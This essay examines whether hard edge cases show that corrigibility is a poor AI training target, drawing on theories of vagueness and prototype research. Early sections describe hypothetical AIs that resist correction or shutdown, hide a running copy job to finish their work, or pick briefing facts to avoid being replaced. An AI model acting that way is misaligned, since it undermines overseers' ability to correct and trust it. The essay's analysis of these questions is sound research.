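# Do Hard Edge Cases Show That Corrigibility Is Not a Simple, Natural Concept?

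## The claim that corrigibility is simple and the objection from hard cases

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its principals correct, modify and shut it down, and to help them do so, without deceiving or manipulating them. A principal is a person or group whose corrections the AI should accept, usually a developer or operator rather than everyone who uses the system. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

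Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the original definition in *Corrigibility*. They wanted a name for this disposition because the opposite one looks like the default. An AI that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping that goal, almost whatever the goal is. If its makers gave it the wrong goal by mistake, it therefore has a reason to resist correction, even if it fully understands that they made a mistake.

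Their definition has four parts. A corrigible AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least to report that they have broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems, so anything it builds must be corrigible too.

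The concept of corrigibility is mostly easy to apply. Suppose an AI is moving a company's records to a new database, and the engineer in charge tells it to stop halfway. It stops and tells her that a copying job it started on another machine is still running, and how to end it. Anyone who understands the word would call this corrigible, and wouldn't say the same of an AI that kept quiet about the copying job so that the work would get finished.

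The objection starts from hard cases, in which informed people cannot say, or do not agree, whether a concept applies. Suppose the engineer's manager cannot decide whether to keep the AI on the project or replace it with another system, and he asks it for a one-page briefing. The AI knows a few hundred relevant facts and has room for ten. All of these facts are true, but the AI can predict fairly well which ten would lead him to keep it and which ten would lead him to replace it. It has to choose, because a random ten would be useless to him, and which ten are most important depends on what he ought to care about, which he is still trying to work out. An AI that picked the facts in order to stay in place would clearly be manipulating him. It is much harder to say which of the pages it might write in good faith would inform him and which would steer him.

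Ordinary honesty does not settle the manager's case. In *Fuzzy Boundaries, Real Concepts*, the blogger orthonormal (2018) prefers a definition on which a communication is dishonest if its author intends it to miscalibrate the recipient, that is, to leave them more or less confident of something than they should be. By this definition, a CV that lists only successes is honest because employers expect that, but the same list could be dishonest under subpoena, where expectations are very different. The definition works well where the reader's expectations are settled, but the manager has no settled expectation about his briefing. He could also end up well calibrated about all ten facts and still have his decision determined by which facts were chosen.

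Soares and colleagues met a version of the same difficulty in a far simpler setting. Their model has an agent, a shutdown button and two moments at which the agent acts. They needed an example of an action that manipulates the programmers into leaving the button alone, so they described an action $a^-$ that compares with some default action $a^*$ as follows:

$$v_N(a^*) > v_N(a^-) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\mathrm{Pr}; a^*) > p(\mathrm{Pr}; a^-)$$

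Here $v_N(a)$ is how well action $a$ serves the goals the programmers wrote down, provided nobody presses the button, and $p(\mathrm{Pr}; a)$ is the chance of a press after that action. So $a^-$ serves those goals less well but makes a press less likely. They immediately added that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an AI might take extra trouble to make sure that a subsystem it builds is corrigible, and its care might reassure the programmers. This would meet the condition without being manipulation.

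### Why simplicity would matter for training

Some researchers think one simple idea underlies the four-part list. Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, but he argues for this view on his own behalf in *0. CAST* (2024). He says that for most of his career he saw corrigibility as a "grab-bag" of attractive properties. He now holds that it is a single intuitive property from which obedience, transparency, willingness to shut down and the rest all follow. CAST, short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", is a proposal to train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other top-level goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, has also raised the possibility that corrigibility has a compact core.

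If Harms is right that corrigibility is simple, a learner needs less information from training to identify it. Suppose the learner can describe the target in 20 bits, in whatever language it uses. The target is then one of about a million candidates of that length ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$). A yes-or-no verdict on an example carries at most one bit, so twenty well-chosen examples could in principle single it out. A target that takes 2,000 bits needs at least 2,000 such verdicts. Real training is far less efficient than this, but the shorter target still has the advantage.

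A simple target should also leave fewer proxies for an AI to learn by mistake. A proxy is something that accompanies the target in the training examples but isn't the target. If the corrigible answer in every example is also the one that pleases the user, an AI may learn to please people, and nobody will notice until the corrigible answer is one the user dislikes. When a target has many parts, there are many ways for an AI to learn most of them and miss one.

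Pessimists also worry about proxies. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, warns that training for corrigibility is liable to produce brittle proxies, meaning behaviour that looks good in training but is aimed slightly wrong, with the error growing as the AI becomes more capable. It also reports that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere have found corrigibility difficult to characterise even in toy models, in ways that suggest it will be difficult to obtain. This comes close to the objection from hard cases. The site also argues that corrigibility runs against the habits of mind that make an AI good at solving problems, but that is a separate objection, because it could be true even if corrigibility were a simple concept.

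Neither side has had much experimental evidence. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) treat conceptual simplicity as part of an untested hypothesis. They propose training models of increasing size, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to see whether corrigible behaviour persists as models grow. According to the notes to Robert Wilbin's October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work had followed from the proposal by then. Meanwhile, some leading AI companies have adopted corrigibility as a goal, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

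### The objection in numbered steps

Written out as an argument, the objection from hard cases runs like this:

1. Corrigibility has hard cases.
2. A concept with hard cases is not sharp.
3. A concept that is not sharp is not compact, not natural or not learnable.
4. So corrigibility is a poor training target.

People find this persuasive because somebody has to label the training examples. If the trainers don't know how to label the manager's briefing, something other than their labels will determine what the AI learns to do with briefings. Two AIs could agree on every labeled example and still handle the briefing differently.

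The conclusion follows only if a good training target has to be compact, natural and learnable, which the numbered steps don't state. That assumption is open to doubt, since engineers routinely train networks to recognise things that nobody can describe briefly. But Harms's case rests on simplicity, so it seems fair to hold corrigibility to that standard.

Hard cases alone also don't show that a concept isn't sharp, because people can fail to agree about a case simply for lack of information. In *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries*, the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams (2025) wonders whether he is procrastinating by writing a blog post while more urgent jobs wait. He suggests that his uncertainty plausibly reflects only his own limitations, and that somebody better placed could know. If so, the case is hard for him but doesn't show that "procrastinating" has a fuzzy edge. A borderline case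 would show that, meaning a hard case that stays unsettled even when people know all the relevant facts. The manager's briefing could be of either kind. A complete record of why the AI chose each fact would settle some versions of the case, but whether it would settle all of them is much less clear.

### Sharp, compact, natural, learnable

The third step of the argument is an inference from one property to three others. In conversation, people often use "simple", "real" or "well-defined" for any of the four, which makes the inference look safer than it is.

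A concept is *sharp* if it has no borderline cases and vague, or fuzzy, if it does. Williams observes that almost everything we ordinarily think and talk about is vague.

A concept is *compact* in a given language of description if someone can state it in few bits in that language. A concept that takes one word of English might take many pages in the vocabulary of physics, so we can't say whether a concept is compact without specifying the language.

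A concept is *natural* if the things it groups share more than the features used to group them, so that findings about some members carry over to others. A doctor who sorts patients by symptoms and then finds that the same drug helps nearly everyone in one group has good reason to think that group is natural.

A concept is *learnable* if a learner can judge new cases correctly after seeing a modest number of examples. Learnability depends on the learner and what it can observe, as well as on the concept.

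Ripe pears show how the four properties differ. "Ripe" is not sharp, because a pear does not become ripe at any exact minute. It is still natural, because ripe pears are not only softer but also taste sweeter, smell stronger and spoil sooner. It is also easy to learn, since a child can pick out ripe pears after handling a few. Whether it is compact depends on the vocabulary used to define it. In English, "ready to eat" is roughly enough, but a chemist who had to define it in terms of sugars, acids and cell walls would need a far longer description.

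The pears that arrived on a Tuesday are a different sort of group. The group is both sharp and compact, since the delivery date decides every case. But a buyer who finds that one Tuesday pear is sweet learns almost nothing about a Tuesday pear from another week, and nobody could learn to recognise the group by handling pears. Or suppose each pear carries a numbered sticker and the stallholder draws forty numbers from a hat. That group is perfectly sharp, because every number is either on her list or off it. It is not compact, since no description will be much shorter than the list itself, and memorising half the list doesn't help anyone guess the other half.

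The example of ripeness is not enough to answer the objection. Someone who accepts the third step can reply that pears are an easy case, because with a half-ripe pear we are unsure how ripe it is, while our doubt about the manager's briefing does not seem to be about the degree of any single quality.

### What comparison with other concepts can test

Without experiments on corrigibility itself, one can test the steps of the objection on familiar concepts. Heaps and bald heads show how a fuzzy boundary affects the clear cases on either side of it. Colour words bear on whether a fuzzy concept can be compact, biological species on whether it can be natural, and the categories inside trained neural networks on whether a machine can learn it. orthonormal argues in this way from planets, honesty and consent. All three have grey areas or could turn out to have them, yet people still find them useful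 and still recognise a flagrant lie as a lie.

If the third step is a claim about every concept, a single concept that is fuzzy but also compact, natural and learnable refutes it. The objector can then reasonably fall back on a weaker claim, that concepts fuzzy in the way corrigibility is tend to make poor training targets. Comparing corrigibility with a known concept gives some evidence against this weaker claim if the two are alike in the respect being tested, and very little otherwise.

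The likeness to ordinary categories could fail in at least two ways. First, the unclarity may have a different source, as the reply about pears suggests. Second, the things that people sort into ordinary categories mostly don't influence how they are sorted. A pear does not adjust its softness to suit a buyer, but the AI that writes the manager's briefing chooses what to include, perhaps after comparing thousands of drafts by the effect each would have on him.

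## What heaps and bald heads show about fuzzy boundaries

Philosophers have studied fuzzy boundaries mostly through the sorites paradox. Its name comes from the Greek word for a heap, and historians usually credit it to the fourth-century BC Greek philosopher Eubulides. The paradox seems to show that a fuzzy boundary undermines our judgments about easy cases as well as hard ones. If that were true, the objection to corrigibility would be much stronger than the four-step version.

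Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, states the paradox for a pile of 10,000 grains. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

1. Ten thousand grains make a heap.
2. Taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

Both premises look true. By the first, 10,000 grains make a heap. By the second, if 10,000 grains make a heap, then 9,999 do, so 9,999 grains make a heap. Applying the second premise again shows that 9,998 do, and after 9,999 rounds we conclude that one grain makes a heap, which is false. Each round uses only *modus ponens*, the rule that from "A" and "if A, then B" we may infer "B", and hardly any rule of logic is more secure.

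The same reasoning also works when adding hairs. A man with one hair on his head is bald, and adding one hair never stops a bald man from being bald, so a man with 100,000 hairs is bald too.

The obvious move is to reject the second premise. Write $H(n)$ for "$n$ grains make a heap". In standard logic, anyone who denies the second premise has to accept this:

$$\exists n\,\big(H(n) \wedge \neg H(n-1)\big)$$

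Some number of grains makes a heap, but one grain fewer does not. That seems to imply an exact boundary, which nobody has ever found.

A few philosophers accept the sorites argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler concluded that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. An opponent of corrigibility who adopted their view would also have to say that nothing is ripe or dishonest, so corrigibility would be no worse off than most other things one might train an AI to aim at. Most philosophers assume that the argument contains a mistake and try to find it. Four of their diagnoses differ considerably about the cases in between, but all aim to preserve the ordinary judgments that 10,000 grains can make a heap and one grain cannot.

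### An exact line that nobody can know

Epistemicists say that the second premise is false. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, argues that there is a grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap, though we cannot know which one. Suppose the smallest heap has 137 grains. Then "if 137 grains make a heap, so do 136" is false, so the argument fails at that step and logic needs no revision. "Heap" still has borderline cases, because even someone who has counted every grain in a pile may be unable to tell whether it is a heap.

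Williamson thinks that the way people use a word fixes the line where it stops applying, and that we don't know where the line is because it could easily have been somewhere else. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he imagines people using "bald" slightly differently, so that it expresses another property, bald*, with a slightly more demanding standard. Speakers could not detect the difference. Someone who calls Jack bald when Jack is only just over the line may be right, but he would have said the same words if "bald" had meant bald*, and they would have been false. He is right by luck, so he doesn't know that Jack is bald.

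Wright (1995) argues in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must give a reason to believe that the lines exist and explain why we can't find them. Williamson explains in detail why we can't find them, but believing that they exist is harder to justify. Mahtani (2018) points out in *Vagueness* that we invented vague words without stipulating their boundaries, so it is unclear what could have put the boundary of "tall" at exactly 177.2 cm instead of 177.3. Part of Williamson's reply is that where our use of a word is evenly balanced, the word does not apply, because a statement is false whenever nothing makes it true. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply works, and it seems a weak reason to believe that the lines exist.

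If Williamson is right and only the number of grains matters, a short statement could still specify exactly what "heap" applies to. The smallest heap could have any number of grains from 2 to 10,000, and 14 bits are enough to pick out one of those 9,999 possibilities. Explaining why the cutoff is at that number would take much longer. On the epistemicist view that Domosławski (2022) examines, even the tiniest change in usage shifts a word's meaning a little, so the explanation would have to cover countless details of how people speak.

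Whether a real pile is a heap depends on its shape as well as its size, and baldness depends on where the hair is as well as how much there is. An exact boundary has to classify every combination of these features and may be irregular, so specifying it might take a very long description. The clear cases would still need only a short one, for instance that a thousand or more grains in a pile make a heap and fewer than five don't.

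### True wherever one draws the line

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. Our use of "heap" makes 10,000 grains a heap and one grain not a heap, but leaves some piles in between undecided. We could close the gap by choosing an exact cutoff. Many cutoffs would fit the settled cases, and each is an acceptable sharpening of the word. Fine's account, called supervaluationism, counts a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise.

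If the smallest heap may have any number of grains from 20 to 500, then "10,000 grains make a heap" is true, and "137 grains make a heap" is neither true nor false. The second premise of the paradox is false, because every sharpening has a line somewhere. Yet no single step from $n$ grains to $n-1$ is false, because each step fails on at most one of the 481 sharpenings.

The same method explains why rules still hold for borderline cases. Fine describes a blob on the border of pink and red. We can say neither that it is pink nor that it is red, but "the blob is pink and red" is plainly false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes it both. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, it is still true that if he is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs. Fine calls these links penumbral connections. A labeller could use them in training. Even if she can't say whether either of two drafts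 of the manager's briefing is manipulative, she may still know that if the milder draft is, the other is too.

Supervaluationists do, however, accept that some number of grains makes a heap and one fewer doesn't, which sounds like an exact line. Critics say this brings back what supervaluationists set out to deny. Supervaluationists reply that there is a line somewhere on every sharpening, but it isn't true of any particular number that the line is there. Similarly, if a town has decided to put one bus stop on a street but hasn't chosen the spot, some house will be the nearest to it, but no particular house is the nearest yet. The view is still hard to square with ordinary usage, since we normally expect "some number has this property" to be true because a particular number has it.

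If Fine is right, a vague concept can be compact even under supervaluationism. He holds that a speaker understands a simple word's hundreds of sharpenings all together, from a common basis and common constraints, rather than one by one. Similarly, "any line from 20 to 500" covers 481 sharpenings with two numbers. Fine compares a vague meaning to "an unfinished picture, with marginal notes for completion". Such a picture can be much quicker to describe than any finished version of it.

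### Steps that are almost true

Degree theorists put truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "$n$ grains make a heap" is completely true for 500 grains or more, completely false for 100 or fewer, and loses the same amount of truth with each grain in between. Each of those 400 grains then costs $1/400 = 0.0025$. In a version that goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" sentence falls short of complete truth by however much its second half is less true than its first:

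$$v(A \rightarrow B) = \min\big(1,\; 1 - v(A) + v(B)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the degree of truth of a sentence. "If 300 grains make a heap, so do 299" has a degree of 0.9975, which is why people readily accept it. But the argument needs 400 such steps, each 0.0025 short of full truth, and these shortfalls add up to 1.

Critics of degree theories ask what could make a sentence true to degree 0.5 rather than 0.51. Another problem comes from Kit Fine's example of a blob on the border between pink and red. If "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both half true, a rule that calculates the degree of an "and" sentence only from the degrees of its parts must give "pink and red" the same degree as "pink and pink". But "pink and red" is false, while "pink and pink" is half true. Some degree theorists, including Dorothy Edgington, therefore use the rules of probability, under which the degree of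 "A and B" depends on more than the degrees of A and B.

A gradual boundary can be described almost as compactly as a sharp one. Égré illustrates this with "tall", using probability instead of degrees of truth. In his model, the threshold for "tall" varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man's height exceeds the threshold is 50% at 180 cm, about 84% at 185 cm and about 98% at 190 cm. The model needs only two numbers, the centre and the standard deviation, to give the probability for every height, while an exact cutoff at 180 cm needs one.

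### The edge of the unclear cases

Supervaluationists and degree theorists both get rid of the one exact line but seem to end up with two, one at each end of the borderline cases. In the degrees example, 500 grains are completely a heap and 499 are not quite one, but nobody can find that line either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, which is the borderline between day and night, though we are just as unsure when twilight itself begins. Borderline cases seem to have borderline cases of their own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

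Adding more zones doesn't help. Sainsbury (1990), in *Concepts Without Boundaries*, finds it absurd to suppose that a single heartbeat ended a child's childhood, or even her definite childhood. Any further zone has edges of the same kind, and "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Not everyone agrees that this regress is real. Diana Raffman observes that people don't go around talking about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that people avoid such talk merely because it is confusing, like talk of a million million.

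A smooth curve might avoid the extra edges. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) models membership with a curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, so there is no point where the clear cases begin. But if the curve is read as a theory of truth, it would be slightly less than completely true that even 10,000 grains make a heap.

Higher-order vagueness means that the line between hard and clear cases is itself vague, so trainers can't exclude exactly the hard cases and label everything else. They can exclude a wider range instead. Someone teaching "heap" can leave out every pile between five grains and five thousand and never risk a doubtful label. But she then loses some good examples and has less influence over how the learner treats the piles in the middle.

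### Concepts without edges

Sainsbury thinks the search for edges is itself the mistake. It is always definite whether something belongs to a set, so if some things are neither definitely red nor definitely not red, there is no set of red things. He points to a picture of the colour spectrum, in which the colours stand out clearly although nobody can see where one stops and the next starts. We learn such concepts from paradigms, which are clear central examples, and from paradigms of their contraries. A child learns what "red" excludes by learning yellow, green and blue. Sainsbury compares these concepts to magnetic poles. Some objects cluster firmly at one pole or another, and others are pulled without joining any cluster.

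On his view, the paradox depends on confusing what a concept doesn't require with what it forbids. The concept of a heap doesn't require us to treat 137 grains differently from 136, but that doesn't mean it forbids us to. A shopkeeper can put red paints on one shelf and yellow paints on another without misusing the word "red", even if the two tubes on either side of the gap are almost identical.

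Sainsbury admits that his account lacks a logic. It explains why nobody has to accept the second premise, but it doesn't give general rules for reasoning safely with vague words. He also foresees the question of where the compulsory cases of "red" stop, and answers that "compulsory" has no boundary either. He leaves the defense of that answer for another occasion.

A concept without boundaries could have a very short description, consisting of a few paradigms and their contraries. These are enough only for a learner who already notices the resemblances that matter, as a child with normal colour vision does with "red". Sainsbury is wary of defining "red" as "sufficiently similar to this", because every puzzle about "red" comes back as a puzzle about "sufficiently similar".

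"Heap" has a short definition in English whichever of the four accounts is right. Égré says that the word, applied to grains, means something like "many grains piled up". "Many" is as vague as "heap", but a definition of a vague word should be vague in the same places. If we used an exact number, we would be deciding cases that the concept leaves open or, if Williamson is right, almost certainly drawing the line in the wrong place.

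So a fuzzy concept can be compact, and the third step of the objection is false as a claim about the compactness of all concepts. But the hard cases of "heap" lie mostly along a single scale, so someone who set aside the example of ripeness for that reason will set this one aside too.

### Where hard cases come from

Some cases are hard only because we don know a fact, as Williams suggested of his procrastinating, and these aren't cases of vagueness. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, contrasts the question whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full with the question whether there is intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy. We can't answer the second because we lack information. We can be ignorant of a rule in the same way. Mahtani imagines a basketball team with an exact minimum height that we happen not to know but could look up in the team's rules. Even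 epistemicists need this distinction, since they think no investigation could tell us where "tall" begins.

We could measure the water in the glass to the last drop and still not want to answer. This is *degree vagueness*, where it is unclear how much of one quantity is enough. Heaps are vague in the same way.

A word has *combination vagueness* when the things it describes usually share several features, and it is unclear which of those features are required when only some are present. Égré traces the idea to the philosophers Arthur Burks, who used the term "combination vagueness" in 1946, and William Alston, who wrote of multidimensional vagueness in 1964. Breakfast, for example, is usually the first meal after a night's sleep, eaten in the morning and made up of certain foods. Suppose a nurse on night shifts wakes at five in the afternoon and has a bowl of porridge. We may know everything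 about her meal and still be unable to say whether it is breakfast, even though our doubt isn't about whether there is enough of some quantity. This is real vagueness, because the meaning of the word doesn't settle the case.

It is also harder to reconcile with compactness than degree vagueness is. Ten features that may each be present or absent give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. If the verdict on each combination were independent of the others, a complete list of verdicts would take 1,024 bits, while "has all ten" would still describe the clearest cases in three words. But the verdicts are seldom independent. Adding a typical feature rarely makes something a worse candidate, so a rule that weighs the features could be far shorter than the list.

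Some accounts of heaps apply to "breakfast" more easily than others. A supervaluationist can say that different features are necessary under different ways of making the word precise, and Fine includes "chair" and "game" among the words his theory covers. Sainsbury can say that the nurse's porridge lies between the poles of breakfast and supper. Degree theorists have more difficulty because they need to rank all the cases. Even with "red", we may be unable to say which of two patches is redder if one is closer to red in hue and the other is brighter.

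A concept can also lack hard cases just because none have come up yet. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* in 1945 for the possibility that new cases will arise that a word's past use doesn't settle. Sainsbury wrote in 1990 that there were no borderline cases between strawberries and raspberries, but that genetic engineering would no doubt soon produce a whole series of them. Fine likewise says that "bald" would still be vague, in the sense that it *could* have borderline cases, even if every man were either hairy or hairless.

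A concept has open texture if it could become vague, even if it has no actual borderline cases yet. If someone grew plants intermediate between strawberries and another fruit, for example, those plants would be borderline cases of degree or combination. Counting hard cases is therefore a poor way to compare concepts, because alignment researchers deliberately invent strange situations for corrigible AIs, while few people have done the same for strawberries.

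The remaining source is a *conflict between two requirements of one concept*. A faithful translation should keep both the meaning of the original and its effect on the reader. When a joke depends on a pun, the translator often has to give up one of these, and people who know both languages perfectly can disagree about which version is more faithful.

Fine uses an artificial example that helps to distinguish such conflicts from vagueness. Suppose a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. These rules don't cover 13, 14 and 15, so the word is vague. Now suppose "nice" has two different rules. Under the first, a number is nice if and only if it is greater than 15, and under the second, if and only if it is greater than 14. The number 15 is then nice under the second rule but not under the first. Fine calls this version of the word ambiguous, because its meaning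 settles too much, whereas a vague word's meaning settles too little. "Faithful" is not ambiguous in the way "bat" is, since a translator tries to satisfy both demands at once. Still, the pun is a hard case because the concept supports two incompatible answers, which isn't vagueness. The concept can be vague as well, if nobody can say how great a loss of sense would outweigh a small gain in effect.

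We can settle a vague case without changing any earlier verdict, as the shopkeeper does with the paints, but to settle a conflict we have to overrule one of the demands, at least for cases of that kind. A short ruling such as "sense before effect" could decide thousands of puns, so a conflict doesn't make a concept long to state. But two people who adopt opposite rulings will be teaching different concepts, even if they agreed about every translation where sense and effect didn't conflict.

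## What furniture, games and odd numbers show about typical members

Combination vagueness looks like a bigger obstacle to a short definition than the vagueness of heaps. The standard example is the word "game". In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common, and tells readers to look instead of assuming there must be something. Many games are competitions, but nobody competes in patience, a card game for one player. Ball games usually have a winner, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis need very different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses needs hardly any.

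Wittgenstein called this pattern *family resemblance*. A woman may have her uncle's nose and her grandmother's walk, though no trait appears in every relative. He also compared it to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if none runs its whole length. If "game" works like this, that would explain why it has the same kind of hard cases as "breakfast".

Wittgenstein didn't think this made "game" a defective word. We explain what a game is by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games. He argued that "stand roughly there", said while pointing to a spot, can be a good instruction. He was answering the logician Gottlob Frege, who had compared a vague concept to an area without clear limits and thought that such an area was not an area at all. But someone who learns a word from examples has to pick up the right similarities, as with Sainsbury's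 paradigms. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a woman asks someone to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. She didn't mean that sort of game, even if she hadn't thought of dice when she asked.

### A definition of "game"

The philosopher Bernard Suits offered a definition anyway in *The Grasshopper* (1978), and complained that Wittgenstein had not followed his own advice to look. In his definition, the players of a game have a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid more efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The players obey these rules and accept them just so that they can play. In Suits's shorter version, playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

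Patience fits this definition easily, although Wittgenstein used it as a counterexample to the idea that all games are competitive. The goal is to get the four suits in order. Anyone could do that in a minute by sorting the pack, but the rules forbid it, and the player accepts the rules because they make the game possible.

Chess is more awkward because its goal, checkmate, is hard to define without mentioning the rules. A defender of Suits can reply that the goal is just a certain arrangement of pieces, which anyone could set up by hand, though we need the rules to know which arrangements count.

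Ring-a-ring-a-roses doesn't fit the definition at all. The children hold hands, go round in a circle and fall down, and no rule makes falling down harder. Someone who accepts the definition has to say it is really a dance that people call a game. That is fairly plausible, but it changes how we use the word. It may also matter that Wittgenstein was writing about the German word *Spiel*, which covers play in general, so the child with the ball is a better example of a *Spiel* than of a game.

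Even if Suits is right, "game" is still vague. A professional footballer accepts the offside rule partly because he wants to be paid, and it isn't clear how much he must care about the game itself to count as accepting the rule "just so that he can play". But Suits's definition is only a sentence or two long. If it is even roughly correct, a word can seem to cover a loose collection of features and still have a short definition.

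Failing to find a definition is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Wittgenstein's examples show that games don't all involve competition, amusement or skill, but games could still share a relation between a goal, some rules and the players' reason for accepting them. That relation is harder to notice because no single part of it is special to games. For the same reason, researchers' failure to characterise corrigibility in toy models is only modest evidence that it has no compact core. But Suits's success with games doesn't show that every such concept has a hidden definition. We should also count how many ordinary judgments we would have to give up to accept a proposed definition, because its defenders can save any definition by dismissing each counterexample as "not really a game".

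### Measuring family resemblance

Wittgenstein relied on a handful of examples. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested his idea on furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They chose 20 members of each category, from obvious ones such as chairs to doubtful ones such as telephones. Other people had already rated each item's *typicality*, or how well it fitted their idea or image of the category. Four hundred students then had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. For "bicycle", a student might list two wheels and pedals.

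The psychologists gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

$$F(i) = \sum_{a \in A(i)} n_a$$

Here $A(i)$ is the set of attributes credited to item $i$, and $n_a$ is the number of items in the category that have attribute $a$. If eight of the 20 pieces of furniture have legs, having legs adds 8 to a chair's score, while an attribute that only the chair has adds 1.

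They then ranked the items by this score and by typicality. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

| Category | Correlation between score and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical members | Attributes shared by the five least typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
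| Vegetables | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In four of the categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two, none was. Some of these common attributes also applied to things outside the category. We eat all fruit, for instance, but we also eat bread. Yet people who were told about the results by Rosch and Mervis generally insisted that the members must have many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. The table suggests that people probably think of the most typical members, which do have a lot in common.

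It also suggests that a category can be natural near its centre and much less so at its edge. If we find that cars, trucks and buses all need regular servicing, we have some reason to think motorcycles do too, but hardly any reason to think skates do, since they were among the least typical vehicles.

But these results can't show that furniture or fruit has no definition. The students wrote down whatever came to mind in 90 seconds, and few people would write "unnecessary obstacles" under "chess". Rosch and Mervis accept that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent defining attributes. They found that people can rank members consistently without a definition in mind.

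This work helped establish *prototype theory*. According to this theory, we represent a category by a prototype, which is a summary of what its members are typically like, and we count something as a member if it is similar enough to the prototype. The theory explains how people could use a word such as "furniture" without knowing any rule. It also predicts hard cases, because some things will be only just similar enough.

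### Learning categories with no common feature

Everyone knows what fruit is before taking part in an experiment, so correlations of this kind say little about learning. Rosch and Mervis therefore had 30 students learn to tell apart two sets of six letter strings. One set looked like this before the experimenters shuffled the letters within each string:

JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter appears in all six strings. J appears in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so the first string scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The two middle strings score 21. The students saw the strings one at a time, said which set each belonged to, and heard whether they were right. They continued until they had gone through all the strings twice without a mistake.

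Students made about 2.8 errors on each of the highest-scoring strings and 5.5 on each of the lowest. After practice, they also recognised the high-scoring strings faster, in 560 milliseconds against 692 for the low-scoring ones, and ranked them as better examples of the set. In a control set where every string had the same score, they made about 6.5 errors on every string.

So people can learn a category that has no common feature, and they learn its central members first. But the students only had to sort strings they had already seen, so they could have succeeded by memorising them. Learning a concept also means being able to classify new cases correctly, which the experiment didn't test. Better evidence comes from ordinary life, where people recognise games and furniture they have never seen before.

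A further experiment showed that learning a category also depends on what it is contrasted with. Twenty new students learned sets whose strings shared letters with the rival set. In the set that had earlier been the control, they made 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most. Rosch and Mervis had to leave out one design because nobody could learn it within the hour when its most central strings overlapped with the rival set. A loosely joined concept may therefore be easy to learn unless the alternatives closely resemble it. This matters for corrigibility because an AI may mistakenly learn to please the user instead, which often calls for the same behaviour.

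### When membership itself is unclear

Typicality is how good an example of a category something is. That is a different question from whether it belongs to the category, so we have to ask about membership directly to find out whether membership is fuzzy.

In *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973), the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like vessels and asked what they would call them. People readily called the narrow ones cups. As the vessels got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", and there was no single width at which everyone switched. When Labov asked them to imagine mashed potato in the vessels, they began to say "bowl" at smaller widths. Width and contents seem to trade off against each other, as they would under a short rule that weighs the features.

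The boundaries also depend on the language. Hampton, in *Concepts and Natural Language*, describes a study in which speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese looked at photographs of 60 containers. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were similar (correlations above 0.90), but agreed much less about which had the same name (correlations between 0.35 and 0.55). Someone who could see all the right similarities would still have to learn from other speakers which containers to call bottles and which to call jars.

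McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students for yes-or-no answers on 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in each of two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. On bookends and other items of middling typicality, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. Firm differences of opinion could explain the disagreement but not the changes, so membership itself seems to be fuzzy for middling items, though it remains clear for items at either end.

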